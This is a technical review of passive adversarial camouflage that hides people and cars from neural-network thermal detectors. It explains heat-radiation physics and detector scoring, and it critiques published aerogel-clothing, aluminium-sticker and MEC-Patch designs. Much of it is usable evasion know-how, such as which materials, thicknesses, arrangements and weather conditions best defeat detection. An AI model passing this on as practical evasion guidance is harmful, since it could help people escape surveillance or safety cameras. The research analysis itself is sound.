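# Passive infrared adversarial camouflage: hiding people and vehicles from thermal object detectors

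## How thermal cameras and detectors find people and vehicles

Passive infrared adversarial camouflage is a covering that makes a neural network miss a person or vehicle in a thermal camera's image. Thermal cameras record heat radiation, so they work in complete darkness. Surveillance systems, driver-assistance systems, rescue drones and military reconnaissance pair them with networks that detect people and vehicles automatically. The covering is made of insulating material or thin metal film and needs no power. A computer chooses where to place the pieces by testing arrangements on such a network. Research groups, most of them in China, have published physical tests against thermal person detectors since 2021 and tests using real cars since 2024.

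### From heat radiation to a grey picture

Every object above absolute zero emits radiation. Objects near room temperature emit a large share of it in the long-wave infrared, at wavelengths of about 8 to 14 micrometres, roughly twenty times longer than those of visible light. "Thermal infrared" here refers to this band. In the common type of thermal camera, each pixel is a microbolometer, a tiny resistor. Incoming radiation warms the resistor and changes its resistance, and a readout circuit measures the change (Das, Matthies and Daftry, 2020, *Online Photometric Calibration of Automatic Gain Thermal Infrared Cameras*). These sensors need no cooling, which makes them small and cheap enough for cars, according to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). *A Survey on Infrared Image & Video Sets* (Danaci and Akagunduz, 2022) notes that they respond more slowly than cooled sensors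 and have lower sensitivity and resolution.

A thermal camera detects radiation from a surface rather than measuring its temperature directly. The surface emits some of this radiation and reflects the rest from its surroundings. How much it emits depends on its temperature and its emissivity, which is the fraction (from 0 to 1) of an ideal black surface's radiation that it emits at the same temperature. In *Dual Band Thermal Videography*, Narayanan, Ramanagopal and Narasimhan (2025) point out that the emitted and reflected parts are of similar size in everyday scenes, so the reflections can't be ignored. The camera captures apparent temperature, the temperature at which an ideal black surface would look equally bright. Near room temperature, the camera's signal rises almost linearly with apparent temperature.

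Each pixel therefore yields one number, which the camera turns into a shade of grey, usually with warm as white and cold as black. The raw number may have 11 or 14 bits, but the picture that people and most detectors receive has 8 bits, or 256 shades. To make good use of these shades, many cameras rescale every frame between its coldest and warmest points. Suppose a scene runs from 10 to 35 °C, with a jacket at 25 °C in front of a wall at 15 °C. Simple linear scaling gives the jacket shade 153 and the wall shade 51. If a hot exhaust pipe at 85 °C then enters the frame, the jacket drops to 51 and the wall to 17. The contrast between them falls by two thirds, although neither has changed temperature. Das and colleagues built their calibration method to undo such shifts.

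The conversion also discards the temperatures. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, describe the usual result: when a person wears heavy clothing or stands in front of a warm surface, the grey contrast collapses and the detector misses the person, even without an adversary.

Near-infrared cameras work differently from thermal cameras, although papers on both use the word "infrared". They record mostly reflected light, at wavelengths of about 0.7 to 1.4 micrometres, just past visible red, so they need a lamp at night. Ordinary camera chips also respond to near-infrared light. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used this in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projecting near-infrared patterns onto traffic signs to make recognition systems misread them. A long-wave thermal camera does not respond to such a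 projection, so results from one band are not evidence about the other.

### What people and cars look like

A person in a thermal picture is usually a fairly even, warm, upright shape. The body keeps its core near 37 °C, and clothing weakens the signal without breaking up the outline. Thermal appearance also changes with the setting. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) photographed the same clothes by day and by night, indoors and outdoors, and the results differed enough that they built four separate surface maps for their computer model. Air temperature also affects detection. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a detector trained on pictures from one temperature range did worse in others, while training on a mixture recovered the accuracy.

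A car's engine is much hotter than the rest of its body. In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) stress this difference in explaining why research on vehicles lagged behind research on pedestrians. They built their computer model from thermal photographs of a real car with its engine running. Earlier vehicle experiments had used model cars, which have no engine and are made of other materials, so a pattern that hides a model car has not been tested against the hot area that a detector could use to find a real one.

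### Boxes, scores and thresholds

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a category, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The raw list contains many overlapping boxes for the same object, so a clean-up step keeps only the highest-scoring box in each cluster. A pattern that lowers only the top score may therefore fail, because the next box in the cluster takes its place. For this reason, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, computed their patches to lower the scores of all the target's boxes.

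Two settings then decide what counts as a detection. The first is the confidence threshold, and the system discards any box that scores below it. Operators can lower the threshold to miss fewer people, but they will get more false alarms. The second is box overlap, which matters only in testing, where researchers compare the detector's box with one that a person drew by hand. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and one sits 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 3,000 pixels out of 5,000, an overlap of 0.6. That meets the common requirement of 0.5 but not a stricter one of 0.7.

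Most thermal detectors are visible-light designs trained further on thermal images. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, compared the main families: YOLOv13, which finds and labels objects in a single pass; Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them; and RF-DETR, which uses the transformer architecture. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) presents a small thermal-only model, based on YOLO11, for detecting children and distant adults in the dark. Camouflage papers tend to test against older detectors. Yong and colleagues (2026) used YOLOv3, from 2018, as their main detector for comparison with earlier work, though they also tested YOLOv8 and others. A high success rate against YOLOv3 is weak evidence that camouflage would work against a camera system bought this year.

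### Counting the misses: ASR and AP

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target images in which the detector misses the target at a stated threshold. Average precision (AP) combines missed objects and false alarms over all score thresholds. At each threshold, precision is the share of boxes scoring at or above it that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets those boxes find. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect score is 1.

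In a hypothetical example, a detector processes five images with one person in each. It scores every person above 0.75 when they wear plain clothing. When they wear a patterned garment, the scores are 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.20, and the detector also draws one false box around a warm lamp, with a score of 0.52.

| Confidence threshold | People missed | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
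| 0.5 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The same garment lowers AP only from 1, the value for plain clothing, to about 0.93, because AP depends only on ranking and the detector still ranks the people above nearly everything else in the pictures. A garment can therefore score 100% on the other measure and look nearly useless by AP. If five more warm objects each draw a false box with a score of 0.70, AP for the garment falls below 0.5, while AP for plain clothing stays at 1.

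Yong and colleagues report that for earlier thermal patches, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 can cut the ASR from over 90% to below 20%. They propose publishing the whole curve of ASR against threshold, which seems right because the person wearing the pattern can't choose the operator's threshold. Most papers report the ASR at only one threshold, which varies from paper to paper. *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) used 0.7, the car-sticker paper used 0.6, and *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used 0.5.

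The formulas differ too. The clothing paper and the car-sticker paper divide the number of misses by the number of all targets, which counts targets the detector would have missed anyway as successes for the pattern. Long and colleagues count only the drop in detections relative to unpatterned targets. If a detector misses 25 of 100 plain cars and 80 of 100 patterned ones, the first formula gives 80% and the second 73%. The difference can matter because, in the car-sticker paper's digital tests, YOLOv3 missed 25% of unmodified cars and Faster R-CNN only 2%.

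AP can also be used to test whether detectors lose much by discarding the temperatures. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a detector given the measured temperature contrast around each target scored 0.022 higher in mean AP (AP averaged over categories or overlap settings) than one given the same contrast estimated from grey values. Replacing the measured contrast with random numbers raised mean AP by another 0.034. Keeping the temperatures may help, but the random-number result makes it hard to attribute much of the gain to the heat information itself.

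### Adversarial patterns, and why printed ones mostly vanish

An adversarial pattern is a change to an image or object, computed to make a neural network give a wrong answer. A program usually places a trial pattern on the target in many pictures, runs the detector, works out which small changes to the pattern would lower the detector's scores, and makes those changes, often repeating the process for hundreds of rounds. To prepare the pattern for real use, the program also varies its size, angle and brightness and adds noise during these rounds. In a digital experiment, the pattern is only drawn into images, while in a physical trial somebody makes the object and films it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* that physical trials are harder because materials do not reproduce the computed pattern exactly, and lighting, rotation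 and folds distort it further.

Working out which changes help is easiest with full access to the detector's internals. A white-box test uses the detector the pattern was computed against. A transfer test uses a different detector, which is closer to a real encounter because the wearer seldom knows what software the camera feeds. Patterns can be much less effective in transfer tests. The pattern that Zhu and colleagues computed for their 2022 clothing cut the AP of its target, YOLOv3, by 87.7% in digital tests, but it cut the AP of three other detectors by only 13.7%, 25.3% and 32.7%. Computing a pattern against several detectors at once narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

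Adversarial patterns for visible light consist mostly of colour and fine texture, which a printer can put on cardboard or a T-shirt. A thermal camera has no colour channels. Two inks on one sheet usually have the same temperature and nearly the same emissivity, so they appear as the same grey and the pattern disappears. Even in materials that do show up, fine detail is hard to reproduce because heat spreads sideways and the sensor has few pixels. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, conclude that a thermal pattern should consist of large, smooth shapes. Yong and colleagues likewise design the patch by computing its outline.

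Colour and thermal appearance are usually separate properties, and *MEC-Patch* (2026) lists them separately for 26 industrial materials. In sunlight, however, dark colours absorb more heat than pale ones. Long and colleagues put the absorbed fraction of incoming solar energy at about 0.9 for black surfaces and 0.2 for white. They printed coloured boards with ordinary ink, and daylight warmed the boards unevenly, producing a thermal pattern. They argue that the effect holds under cloud as well as sun, but it does not last through the night, when thermal cameras are most useful.

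### Passive and active ways to change the picture

Two passive methods reduce the infrared a surface emits. Insulation, such as a blanket of aerogel (a very light, porous solid), slows heat flow from the body, so the outer face stays close to air temperature and looks dark against warm clothing. Low-emissivity film reduces emission without cooling the surface. Aluminium has an emissivity of around 0.1 and a car's surface around 0.8, so foil on a warm door emits far less than the paint beside it and reflects infrared from whatever it faces.

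Active methods heat or cool the surface, or switch it electrically. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) used an active method in the first physical test against thermal person detectors, *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, and the same group later made clothes with carbon heaters. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *AdvDyn* that heating runs down batteries and that heat leaks across the edges of the pattern and blurs it. They instead use a grid of 24 cells whose emissivity changes with an electrical signal, so the wearer can switch patterns as the background changes. Fixed materials keep sharp edges but offer only two or three shades.

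Researchers disagree about whether hot and cold pastes count as passive. Hu and colleagues call them passive because they need no battery. Zhu and colleagues, in their 2026 clothing paper, group them with heating and cooling devices. The second grouping makes more physical sense, since a cold paste works only while it stays cold. Results for pastes are therefore poor evidence of how long an insulating patch or a metal film would keep working.

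### Ordinary and adversarial thermal camouflage

Ordinary thermal camouflage uses insulation, cooling or low-emissivity surfaces to reduce the contrast between a target and its background. It rarely hides the target completely. Zhu and colleagues observe in the 2022 paper that a person has to breathe, so some heat always escapes, and that a surface that matches cold grass will stand out against a sunlit wall.

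Adversarial camouflage adds contrast by placing cold-looking patches on a warm body, or dull ones on a warm car, in an arrangement that lowers the detector's score. The patches don't have to blend into the background, and a guard watching the same thermal screen might notice the wearer before anyone else in the picture.

The two methods can use the same material, so a fair test has to separate the effect of the arrangement from that of the material. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues tested four garments on five volunteers, who turned on the spot in front of a thermal camera. Ordinary clothing lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 4.0%. A fully insulated garment, the closest of the four to ordinary camouflage, lowered it by 22.8%, and randomly arranged insulating blocks lowered it by 28.3%. The computed arrangement lowered it by 64.6%. More than half of that drop therefore came from the arrangement of the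 blocks, at least against the detector for which the group computed the pattern.

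## What heat physics allows a passive pattern to look like

How dark a real patch looks to a thermal camera depends on its temperature, its emissivity and the objects around it, whereas an algorithm can draw a dark patch anywhere on a picture of a person or a car. A few lines of algebra predict a real patch's appearance fairly well, and they explain why the same strip of foil can look 35°C colder than the paint beside it in one place and identical to the paint in another.

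### The radiation that reaches the camera

Let T be the temperature of a surface, S the temperature of its surroundings, and B(T) the radiation that an ideal black surface would emit at temperature T. A surface with emissivity ε emits εB(T). Good emitters are equally good absorbers (Kirchhoff's law), so an opaque surface absorbs a fraction ε of the radiation arriving from its surroundings and reflects the remaining 1 − ε. The total leaving the surface is

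L = εB(T) + (1 − ε)B(S)

*Material-Segmented Per-Pixel Emissivity Correction for Thermographic Anomaly Detection* (Klingspon, McAvoy and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version of the equation, in which the air transmits only part of L and adds radiation of its own. *Effects of Ambient Temperature and Relative Humidity on Subsurface Defect Detection* gives the same equation for inspecting concrete. The correction for air is small over a few tens of metres in clear conditions.

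The equation can also take the form L = B(S) + ε(B(T) − B(S)). If two materials lie side by side at the same temperature and face the same surroundings, the first term cancels when one subtracts them, which leaves

L₁ − L₂ = (ε₁ − ε₂)(B(T) − B(S))

The first bracket depends on the materials and the second on the scene. When the surface is as warm as its surroundings, the second bracket is zero and no choice of materials will produce a pattern. Klingspon and colleagues, who wanted to correct thermal photographs of monuments for emissivity, stress that this result is exact. Nobody can test such a correction in a scene without temperature differences.

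### One car panel in four settings

Summed over all wavelengths, B(T) is σT⁴, where T is in kelvin and σ is a constant that cancels out in the calculation below. For example, a car panel at 30°C might be half painted and half covered in aluminium film, with emissivities of 0.8 and 0.1, the values Zhu and colleagues used for their car stickers. In surroundings at 20°C, the paint sends out as much radiation as a black surface whose T⁴ is 0.8 × 303.15⁴ + 0.2 × 293.15⁴. That surface would be at 301.2 K, or 28.1°C. The same calculation for the film gives 21.0°C. The table repeats the calculation for other surroundings, with differences taken before rounding.

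| What the panel faces | Apparent temperature of paint | Apparent temperature of film | Film looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky, effectively −20°C | 21.9°C | −13.6°C | 35.5°C colder |
| Walls and ground at 20°C | 28.1°C | 21.0°C | 7.0°C colder |
| Walls and ground at 30°C | 30.0°C | 30.0°C | the same |
| Walls and ground at 40°C | 32.1°C | 39.0°C | 7.0°C warmer |

The case in the last row is plausible. *Public transit infrastructure and heat perceptions in hot and dry climates* reports a mean of 54.7°C for sunlit asphalt at bus stops, so a shaded car facing a sunny street could easily be cooler than the asphalt its doors reflect.

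A real camera gives somewhat different numbers from those in the table. Counting only the radiation between 8 and 14 micrometres barely changes them, as long as the temperatures of the surroundings are those the camera would record. The sky has no single temperature, but *Refining Atmosphere Profiles for Aerial Target Detection Models* shows how to calculate an equivalent one from the sky's spectrum and the camera's response, so two cameras under the same sky can need different values. Formulas for the whole spectrum are a poor substitute because, as *Cooling Performance and Thermal Radiation Model of Asphalt Mixture* notes, they rarely account for the band from 8 to 14 micrometres, where the air is most transparent. Clouds add radiation of their own, and *StarDICE II* describes the calibration of a small thermal camera to detect thin cirrus from it. The −20°C in the table is a round figure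 for a clear sky and may be well off on a given night.

The emissivities are also uncertain. The 0.8 for car paint is fairly low. IFRF's *What data is available on the emissivity of coatings* gives 0.95 for white enamel and 0.87 for shiny black varnish. With paint at 0.93, the gap in the 20°C row grows from 7.0 to 8.3°C, a small change compared with the effect of moving the car.

### Measurements of the reflected part

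An active device provides a clean test of the contrast equation. In *Graphene Based Adaptive Thermal Camouflage*, Salihoglu, Uzlu and colleagues (2018) built a thin sheet of layered graphene whose emissivity drops from 0.76 to 0.33 when they apply 3.5 volts. Its temperature stays the same, so any change in the thermal image comes from the change in emissivity. The sheet's apparent temperature changed most when the object underneath was much warmer than the room. When the object was at room temperature, switching the voltage had no effect because the extra reflection made up for the lost emission. On an object colder than the room, lowering the emissivity made the sheet look warmer. The researchers also filmed a gold-coated surface, which reflects nearly everything, and it always appeared to be at room temperature.

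Indoors, radiation from the room limits how cold any low-emissivity surface can look. *Graphene-enabled adaptive infrared textiles* (2020) reports this limit for a switchable cotton device in a laboratory at 21°C.

Outdoors, the lowest apparent temperature a passive surface can have is much lower if it faces the sky. In *Study and Modelling of Effect of Tilt Angle on Thermal Signatures*, Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues (2025) painted five areas of an aluminium plate with coatings whose emissivities ranged from 0.40 to 0.93. They filmed the plate from 30 metres away in an open field in Jodhpur, India, for 24 hours on each of three days in different seasons, tilting it in steps of 10 degrees. When the plate leaned towards the sandy ground, its apparent temperature hardly changed with tilt, whatever the paint. When it leaned towards the sky, the low-emissivity paints looked 8 to 10°C colder in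 the long-wave band. The effect was strongest at night. By day, the sun's heat roughly cancelled it for tilts up to 30 degrees.

The least emissive part of that plate had an emissivity of 0.40, so it reflected 60% of the radiation from the sky. Aluminium film with an emissivity of 0.1 reflects 90% and should show a larger effect. Aerial surveys are consistent with this. *Estimation of Building Rooftop Temperature from High Spatial Resolution Aerial Thermal Images* (2020) estimated asphalt roof temperatures with a typical error of 0.7°C, but the error was 11.8°C for metal roofs, and it underestimated the temperature of every one. Failing to account for reflected cold sky would produce that error, although a wrong emissivity in the correction could also contribute.

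The same film therefore appears in several shades on a car. Film on the roof and bonnet mostly reflects sky to a camera above, while film on the doors reflects roughly what is behind a roadside camera, such as a wall, a hedge or another car. Zhu and colleagues gave their stickers a single grey value in the computer model and varied it at random during optimisation. This accounts for some of the spread in shade, but not for a roof that is reliably darker than the doors.

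### The claim that contrast stays constant

*MEC-Patch*, a design for hiding vehicles from paired visible and thermal cameras, uses a simpler formula in which the brightness of each piece of material depends only on its own emission, εσT⁴. A rise in ambient temperature then multiplies the brightness of every piece by the same factor, so the paper concludes that relative contrast is stable from −20 to 50°C. It leaves out reflection, arguing that an object's own emission dominates when the object is warmer than its environment.

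That is true for paint: in the 20°C row of the table, emission makes up 82% of the radiation leaving the painted half. For the aluminium half, it makes up 11%, and only 19% even under the cold sky. Reflection therefore dominates for the materials meant to make the dark parts of the pattern. *Absorption-Based, Passive Range Imaging from Hyperspectral Thermal Measurements* (2023) also drops the reflected term, but justifies this for natural objects with high emissivity, such as vegetation.

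If only emission is counted, the painted half of the 30°C panel would look like 14°C and the aluminium half like −103°C. The predicted gap is 116°C, whereas the full equation gives 7°C in surroundings at 20°C. *MEC-Patch* also lists an emissivity of 0.04 for aluminium foil, for which the emission-only formula would give −138°C, far below anything a thermal camera would record from foil in a street.

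A surface's brightness is L = B(S) + ε(B(T) − B(S)), where ε is its emissivity, T is its temperature, S is the temperature of its surroundings, and B is blackbody radiance. Brightness therefore varies linearly with emissivity. If three materials have the same temperature and surroundings, the differences in their brightness stay in the same ratio whatever the weather. But the contrast disappears when the surface and surroundings are at the same temperature, and the pattern turns into its own negative when the surroundings are warmer. Automatic gain doesn't restore weak contrast if the frame also contains something much hotter or colder than the patch.

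So the claim is wrong about how visible the pattern is. The attack results in *MEC-Patch* can't reveal the problem because they come from simulated scenes rendered with the emission-only formula.

### Insulation on a warm body

For an insulating patch, suppose the skin is at 33°C and the air at A. Heat flows through the patch at a rate of (33 − F)/R per square metre, where F is the temperature of the outer face and R is the patch's thermal resistance, its thickness divided by its conductivity. It leaves the outer face at a rate of h(F − A), where h describes how easily the surface gives up heat. Once temperatures settle, the two rates are equal, and

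F = A + (33 − A)/(1 + hR)

Zhu and colleagues used 6 mm of aerogel in their 2026 clothing. Aerogel blankets typically conduct about 0.02 watts per metre per degree, which makes R equal to 0.3. For a person standing indoors, h is about 10 watts per square metre per degree. Roughly half of that is radiation, calculated from the T⁴ law, and the rest is heat carried away by slow-moving air. This makes hR equal to 3, so the outer face is warmer than the air by a quarter of the temperature difference between skin and air. In 20°C air, it settles at 23.3°C.

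Thin fabric with a little trapped air has a resistance of perhaps 0.045. Its outer face keeps 69% of the difference and settles at 29.0°C, so the patch looks nearly 6°C colder than the fabric. This result doesn't depend much on the patch's conductivity. At 0.03 instead of 0.02, the patch would be at 24.3°C.

Air temperature matters far more. With these values, the pattern gains about 0.44°C of contrast for every degree that skin is warmer than the air. That gives 10°C of contrast in 10°C air, but less than half a degree in 32°C air, where the patch is at 32.3°C and the fabric at 32.7°C. The equation matches the fading that Zhu and colleagues report above about 30°C. In air hotter than skin, the patch would be warmer than the fabric, although sweat complicates the calculation.

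In the 2026 clothing, the aerogel is on the inside of the coat, but the pattern still appears on the outside. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the penetrating ability of infrared imaging. The heat balance explains it without penetration, because the fabric over an aerogel patch receives less heat from the body and so is cooler than the fabric next to it.

Indoors, low-emissivity film on the outside of clothing would work at least as well as the aerogel. On a garment at about 30°C in a 20°C room, film with an emissivity of 0.1 would appear to be at 21°C, slightly colder than the aerogel, and it would be a small fraction of the thickness. In a room at 32°C, the film would fail for the same reason as the aerogel. Outdoors on a hot, clear evening, only the warm air can cool the aerogel, while film on the wearer's shoulders can still reflect cold sky. Film on the chest and back would benefit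 less, because an upright surface faces the ground as much as the sky, and the sky near the horizon is warmer than the sky overhead.

### Sun, wind, rain and engine heat

The sun emits mostly at shorter wavelengths than a thermal camera detects, so the camera receives very little reflected sunlight. The 2023 range-imaging paper treats it as usually negligible in the long-wave band. Sunlight matters because it heats dark colours more. Among the paints that Tiwari and colleagues tested, a white one had an emissivity of 0.90 and absorbed 23% of sunlight, while a military green had an emissivity of 0.93 and absorbed 95%. In daylight their temperatures differed by about 5°C. Both were on the same 3 mm aluminium plate, which conducts heat well, so separate panels would probably have differed by more.

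Temperature differences can be large on everyday objects. *Daytime radiative cooling semi-transparent roof tile coating* reports that uncoated roof tiles on test boxes reached temperatures from 60°C for grey to 69°C for blue in 35°C air. The bus-stop study found a smaller average difference on coated metal benches, which averaged 37.9°C in sun and 33.0°C in shade in the morning, but some benches exceeded 60°C.

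Film on a car stands out more from the paint when the panel is hot. At 60°C in surroundings at 20°C, paint would look like 53°C and film like 25°C, a gap of 28°C instead of 7°C. A running engine also increases the contrast on the bonnet, but the grille, the exhaust and the gaps between stickers stay as bright as they were without the film. With the engine off, the panels drift towards air temperature, which Zhu and colleagues suggest made their stickers less distinct after an hour. The equation predicts the least contrast in an underground car park, where a car left overnight ends up at about the same temperature as the walls. A car left under a clear sky keeps some contrast on its roof all night.

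Sunlight reduces the contrast between an insulating patch on a person and the thin fabric around it, and can reverse it. The insulation keeps the sun's heat from passing inwards, so the patch's outer face warms up more than the fabric does. In the heat balance above, with air at 20°C, 130 watts per square metre of absorbed sunlight brings patch and fabric to the same temperature, and any more makes the patch look warmer. Full sun delivers up to about 1,000 watts per square metre to a surface facing it, so even white clothing, which absorbs about a fifth, could absorb more than 130 watts per square metre on its sunny side. This rough calculation holds the skin at 33°C and ignores the cooling effect of the sky, but it gives reason to doubt that a pattern tested at night would look the same at noon.

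Wind brings every surface closer to air temperature. *The Role of Ceramics*, a study of solar collectors, assumes that moving air carries away 25 watts per square metre per degree. Adding about 5 for radiation puts the aerogel patch at 21.3°C and the fabric at 25.5°C, so the contrast falls from nearly 6°C to about 4°C. Wind also reduces how much sunlight heats the surfaces, so it would now take about 390 watts per square metre of sunlight to cancel the pattern. Gusts add a varying error, and the study of roofs found that they shifted the measured temperature of the same roof between overlapping pictures.

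Rain could erase a pattern made with film. IFRF lists the emissivity of water as 0.95, and a layer a few hundredths of a millimetre thick absorbs most long-wave radiation. An unbroken layer of water would hide the whole pattern by giving film and paint the same emissivity, while separate droplets would hide only part of it. Dew has the same effect, and tends to form on clear nights, when the cold sky would otherwise give the film its best contrast. The effect of water on insulated clothing is harder to predict. Evaporation cools wet fabric, but any water that soaks into the insulation conducts heat about thirty times as well as aerogel.

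### How much detail a pattern can hold

These equations also limit which optimised patterns can physically be made. A single insulating material gives two shades, covered and uncovered. A designer can add shades by varying the thickness, but each extra millimetre lowers the surface temperature less than the one before. In 20°C air, the outer face is at 25.2°C with 3 mm of aerogel, 23.3°C with 6 mm and 21.9°C with 12 mm, and no thickness brings it below air temperature.

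In theory, films and coatings offer more steps in apparent temperature. *MEC-Patch* lists anodised aluminium at emissivities from 0.25 to 0.82, depending on oxide thickness and finish. On a 30°C panel in 20°C surroundings, that whole range produces a difference of less than 6°C in apparent temperature, and the steps all shrink or grow together as the weather changes. Using two materials with very different emissivities is therefore safer than using five with similar ones.

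Colour narrows the choice further. *MEC-Patch*'s text describes aluminium coated to look dark while keeping an emissivity of about 0.15, but its list gives 0.55 for black anodised aluminium and 0.82 for deep black. Ageing can remove the contrast altogether. Klingspon and colleagues give emissivities of 0.85 to 0.98 for weathered architectural metal, compared with 0.15 to 0.35 for polished metal. A measurement on clean film is therefore a poor guide to the emissivity of film after a winter on a car.

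Heat flowing sideways blurs any pattern made of temperature differences. In a thin sheet, a step in temperature fades over a distance of roughly √(kd/h), where k is the sheet's conductivity, d is its thickness and h is the heat transfer coefficient at its surface. For a steel panel 0.8 mm thick, with k about 50 W/m·K and h of 10 W/m²·K, the distance is 6 cm. Warm and cool spots on a car door therefore spread into each other unless they are much wider than a hand. In aerogel the distance is only about 3 mm, so the blurring that Chen and colleagues describe for heated patterns is a minor problem for insulating patches. Film avoids the blurring because emissivity changes abruptly at the film's edge, even if the metal beneath is all at one temperature.

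The camera usually sets a coarser limit. Zhu and colleagues trained their detectors on images from a FLIR Tau2 camera with 640 by 512 pixels and a 13 mm lens. Its pixels are 17 micrometres apart, so at 40 metres each one covers 0.017 × 40/13 metres, or 5.2 cm. A person 1.75 metres tall is then 33 pixels high, and one of the 6 cm aerogel squares from the 2026 clothing is barely more than a pixel wide. Unless the square lines up with the pixel grid, its cold signal is shared among neighbouring pixels. A feature must be at least two pixels wide, about 10 cm here, to guarantee that it fills one completely. Diffraction adds more blur, since even a perfect f/1.0 lens spreads a point of long-wave radiation over a disc about 24 micrometres across, which is wider than a pixel.

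At 10 metres the same square is between four and five pixels wide and has a recognisable shape. A longer lens keeps the shape recognisable from farther away. The camera that Tiwari and colleagues used has 640 pixels across a 12-degree view, so each pixel covers 1.3 cm at 40 metres. It would record the square at that distance about as well as the Tau2 does at 10 metres. The distance at which a pattern stops being recognisable therefore means little unless the lens is also specified.

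A pattern too fine for the camera to resolve still changes the image, because each pixel averages the area it covers. If squares 5.7°C colder than the fabric cover a quarter of a jacket, a distant camera records the whole jacket as about 1.4°C cooler. At that range the arrangement of the squares no longer matters, and the pattern provides only weak, ordinary camouflage.

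## What bench measurements show about the materials

Predicting how a covering will look to a thermal camera requires knowing its thickness, thermal conductivity and emissivity. Camouflage papers report little of this. Most discuss the choice of material in only a sentence or two before describing how people or cars were filmed, and a few of those sentences are wrong.

### The comparison that led to aerogel

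Later papers rely on a comparison by the Tsinghua University group that made the 2022 insulated clothing. Zhu and colleagues compared cotton, polyester, Teflon tape, polyimide tape and aerogel, and found that aerogel insulated best and stayed stable over time. They describe this result in words and put the measured values and the length of the test in a supplement. Their 2026 clothing paper lists the same materials plus rubber tape, reaches the same conclusion and again gives no temperatures.

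The ranking is almost certainly right, but the tapes were unlikely to insulate well. Such tapes are usually about a tenth of a millimetre thick and conduct roughly 0.2 watts per metre per degree, so 6 mm of aerogel has about 600 times their thermal resistance. With skin at 33°C and air at 20°C, a layer of tape would cool the outside of a thin shirt by about 0.03°C. Polyimide and Teflon tapes are useful because they survive high temperatures, which doesn't make them good at slowing the loss of body heat.

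Thick ordinary cloth would have been a better comparison for aerogel than thin fabric. Felt conducts heat about twice as well as aerogel, and 6 mm of it would settle at about 25.2°C in the same conditions. That is only about 2°C warmer than aerogel, at 23.3°C, while thin fabric settles at 29.0°C.

It's also unsurprising that the aerogel stayed stable. A 6 mm patch holds so little heat that the temperature of its outer face should settle within about five minutes, apart from slow changes in the skin underneath. The patch contains nothing that gets used up, so in a longer test on a warm body in a steady room, its temperature should stay nearly constant until sweat soaks it or something squashes it. The longest published run is a trial with a detector, in which the 2026 clothing's success rate fell from 83% to 78% over five hours. Zhu and colleagues credit the stable insulation for keeping the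 drop small. They don't explain why the rate dropped at all, and a success rate can't show whether the patches had warmed.

Metal is thinner than aerogel. According to the 2026 paper, aluminium is also cheap and has low emissivity, but metal composites are sensitive to the shape of their surface. This is a problem on clothing because each crease tilts part of a metal film towards something different, such as the ceiling, the floor or the wearer's own arm, so the parts reflect different things and show up in different shades. An aerogel patch emits mostly its own radiation, so folds change its appearance less.

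Aerogel blanket is bulky. At this thickness it weighs about a kilogram per square metre, which is tolerable in small patches, but it is stiff and keeps the wearer warm. Pressing it flat, for instance under a rucksack strap, reduces its thermal resistance. The 2022 clothing took seven people 15 days to make. It had the insulation on the outside, and the group later conceded that it looked strange. Moving the patches inside the coat fixed its appearance.

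### Aerogel has a cold surface, not a low emissivity

An aerogel patch looks dark in a thermal image because its outer face is cooler than the clothing around it. Silica, the usual solid in aerogel blankets, absorbs strongly at wavelengths around 9 micrometres, and so emits strongly there too. *Multispectral Invisible Coating* (Kim, Yu and Ro, 2023) is therefore wrong to cite the 2022 aerogel clothing as an example of arranging low-emissivity materials on the body.

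In the car-sticker paper, Zhu and colleagues at Tsinghua distinguish aluminium film, which changes emissivity, from earlier methods that change surface temperature, including their own aerogel clothing. Marin (2025), in *How to Hide*, a review of camouflage from ultraviolet to infrared, also treats insulation and control of emission as separate routes. In *AdvDyn*, Chen and colleagues make a different error by grouping the same clothing with phase-change materials, which absorb or release heat as they melt or freeze. Aerogel blanket insulates without melting or freezing.

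Some aerogel products do store heat, which may add to the confusion. The trade publication Novus Light describes an aerogel composite film that warms slowly under simulated sunlight and gradually releases the heat when the lamp goes off, so its temperature tracks that of its surroundings. This effect depends on the film's recent heating and cooling, and is very small in plain aerogel blanket.

A contact thermometer would show whether a material that looks cold to a thermal camera is actually cold or just emits little infrared. An aerogel patch would have a cold surface, while low-emissivity film would be warmer than it looks. With skin at 33°C and both air and walls at 20°C, a thin shirt settles at about 29.0°C. Covering it with a film of emissivity 0.06 blocks most of the shirt's radiation, so the cloth underneath warms to about 30.5°C, but on camera the film appears about 8°C colder than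 the bare shirt.

Aerogel would do very little on a car that has stood overnight, because there is no heat for it to block. In a room with cool air and warm walls, the aerogel would keep much of its contrast, while the film could lose all of its contrast.

### The coat is not transparent

The heat balance explains the pattern on the outside of the 2026 coat without the "penetrating ability" that Zhu and colleagues credit. In a 2021 paper, the group similarly listed seeing behind obstacles as a strength of thermal cameras, giving the example of a person hiding in bushes. In that case, the radiation comes through the gaps between the leaves.

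Ordinary cotton or polyester cloth lets through a few per cent of long-wave radiation at most, so engineers who wanted clothing that lets body heat radiate away have had to design special fabrics.

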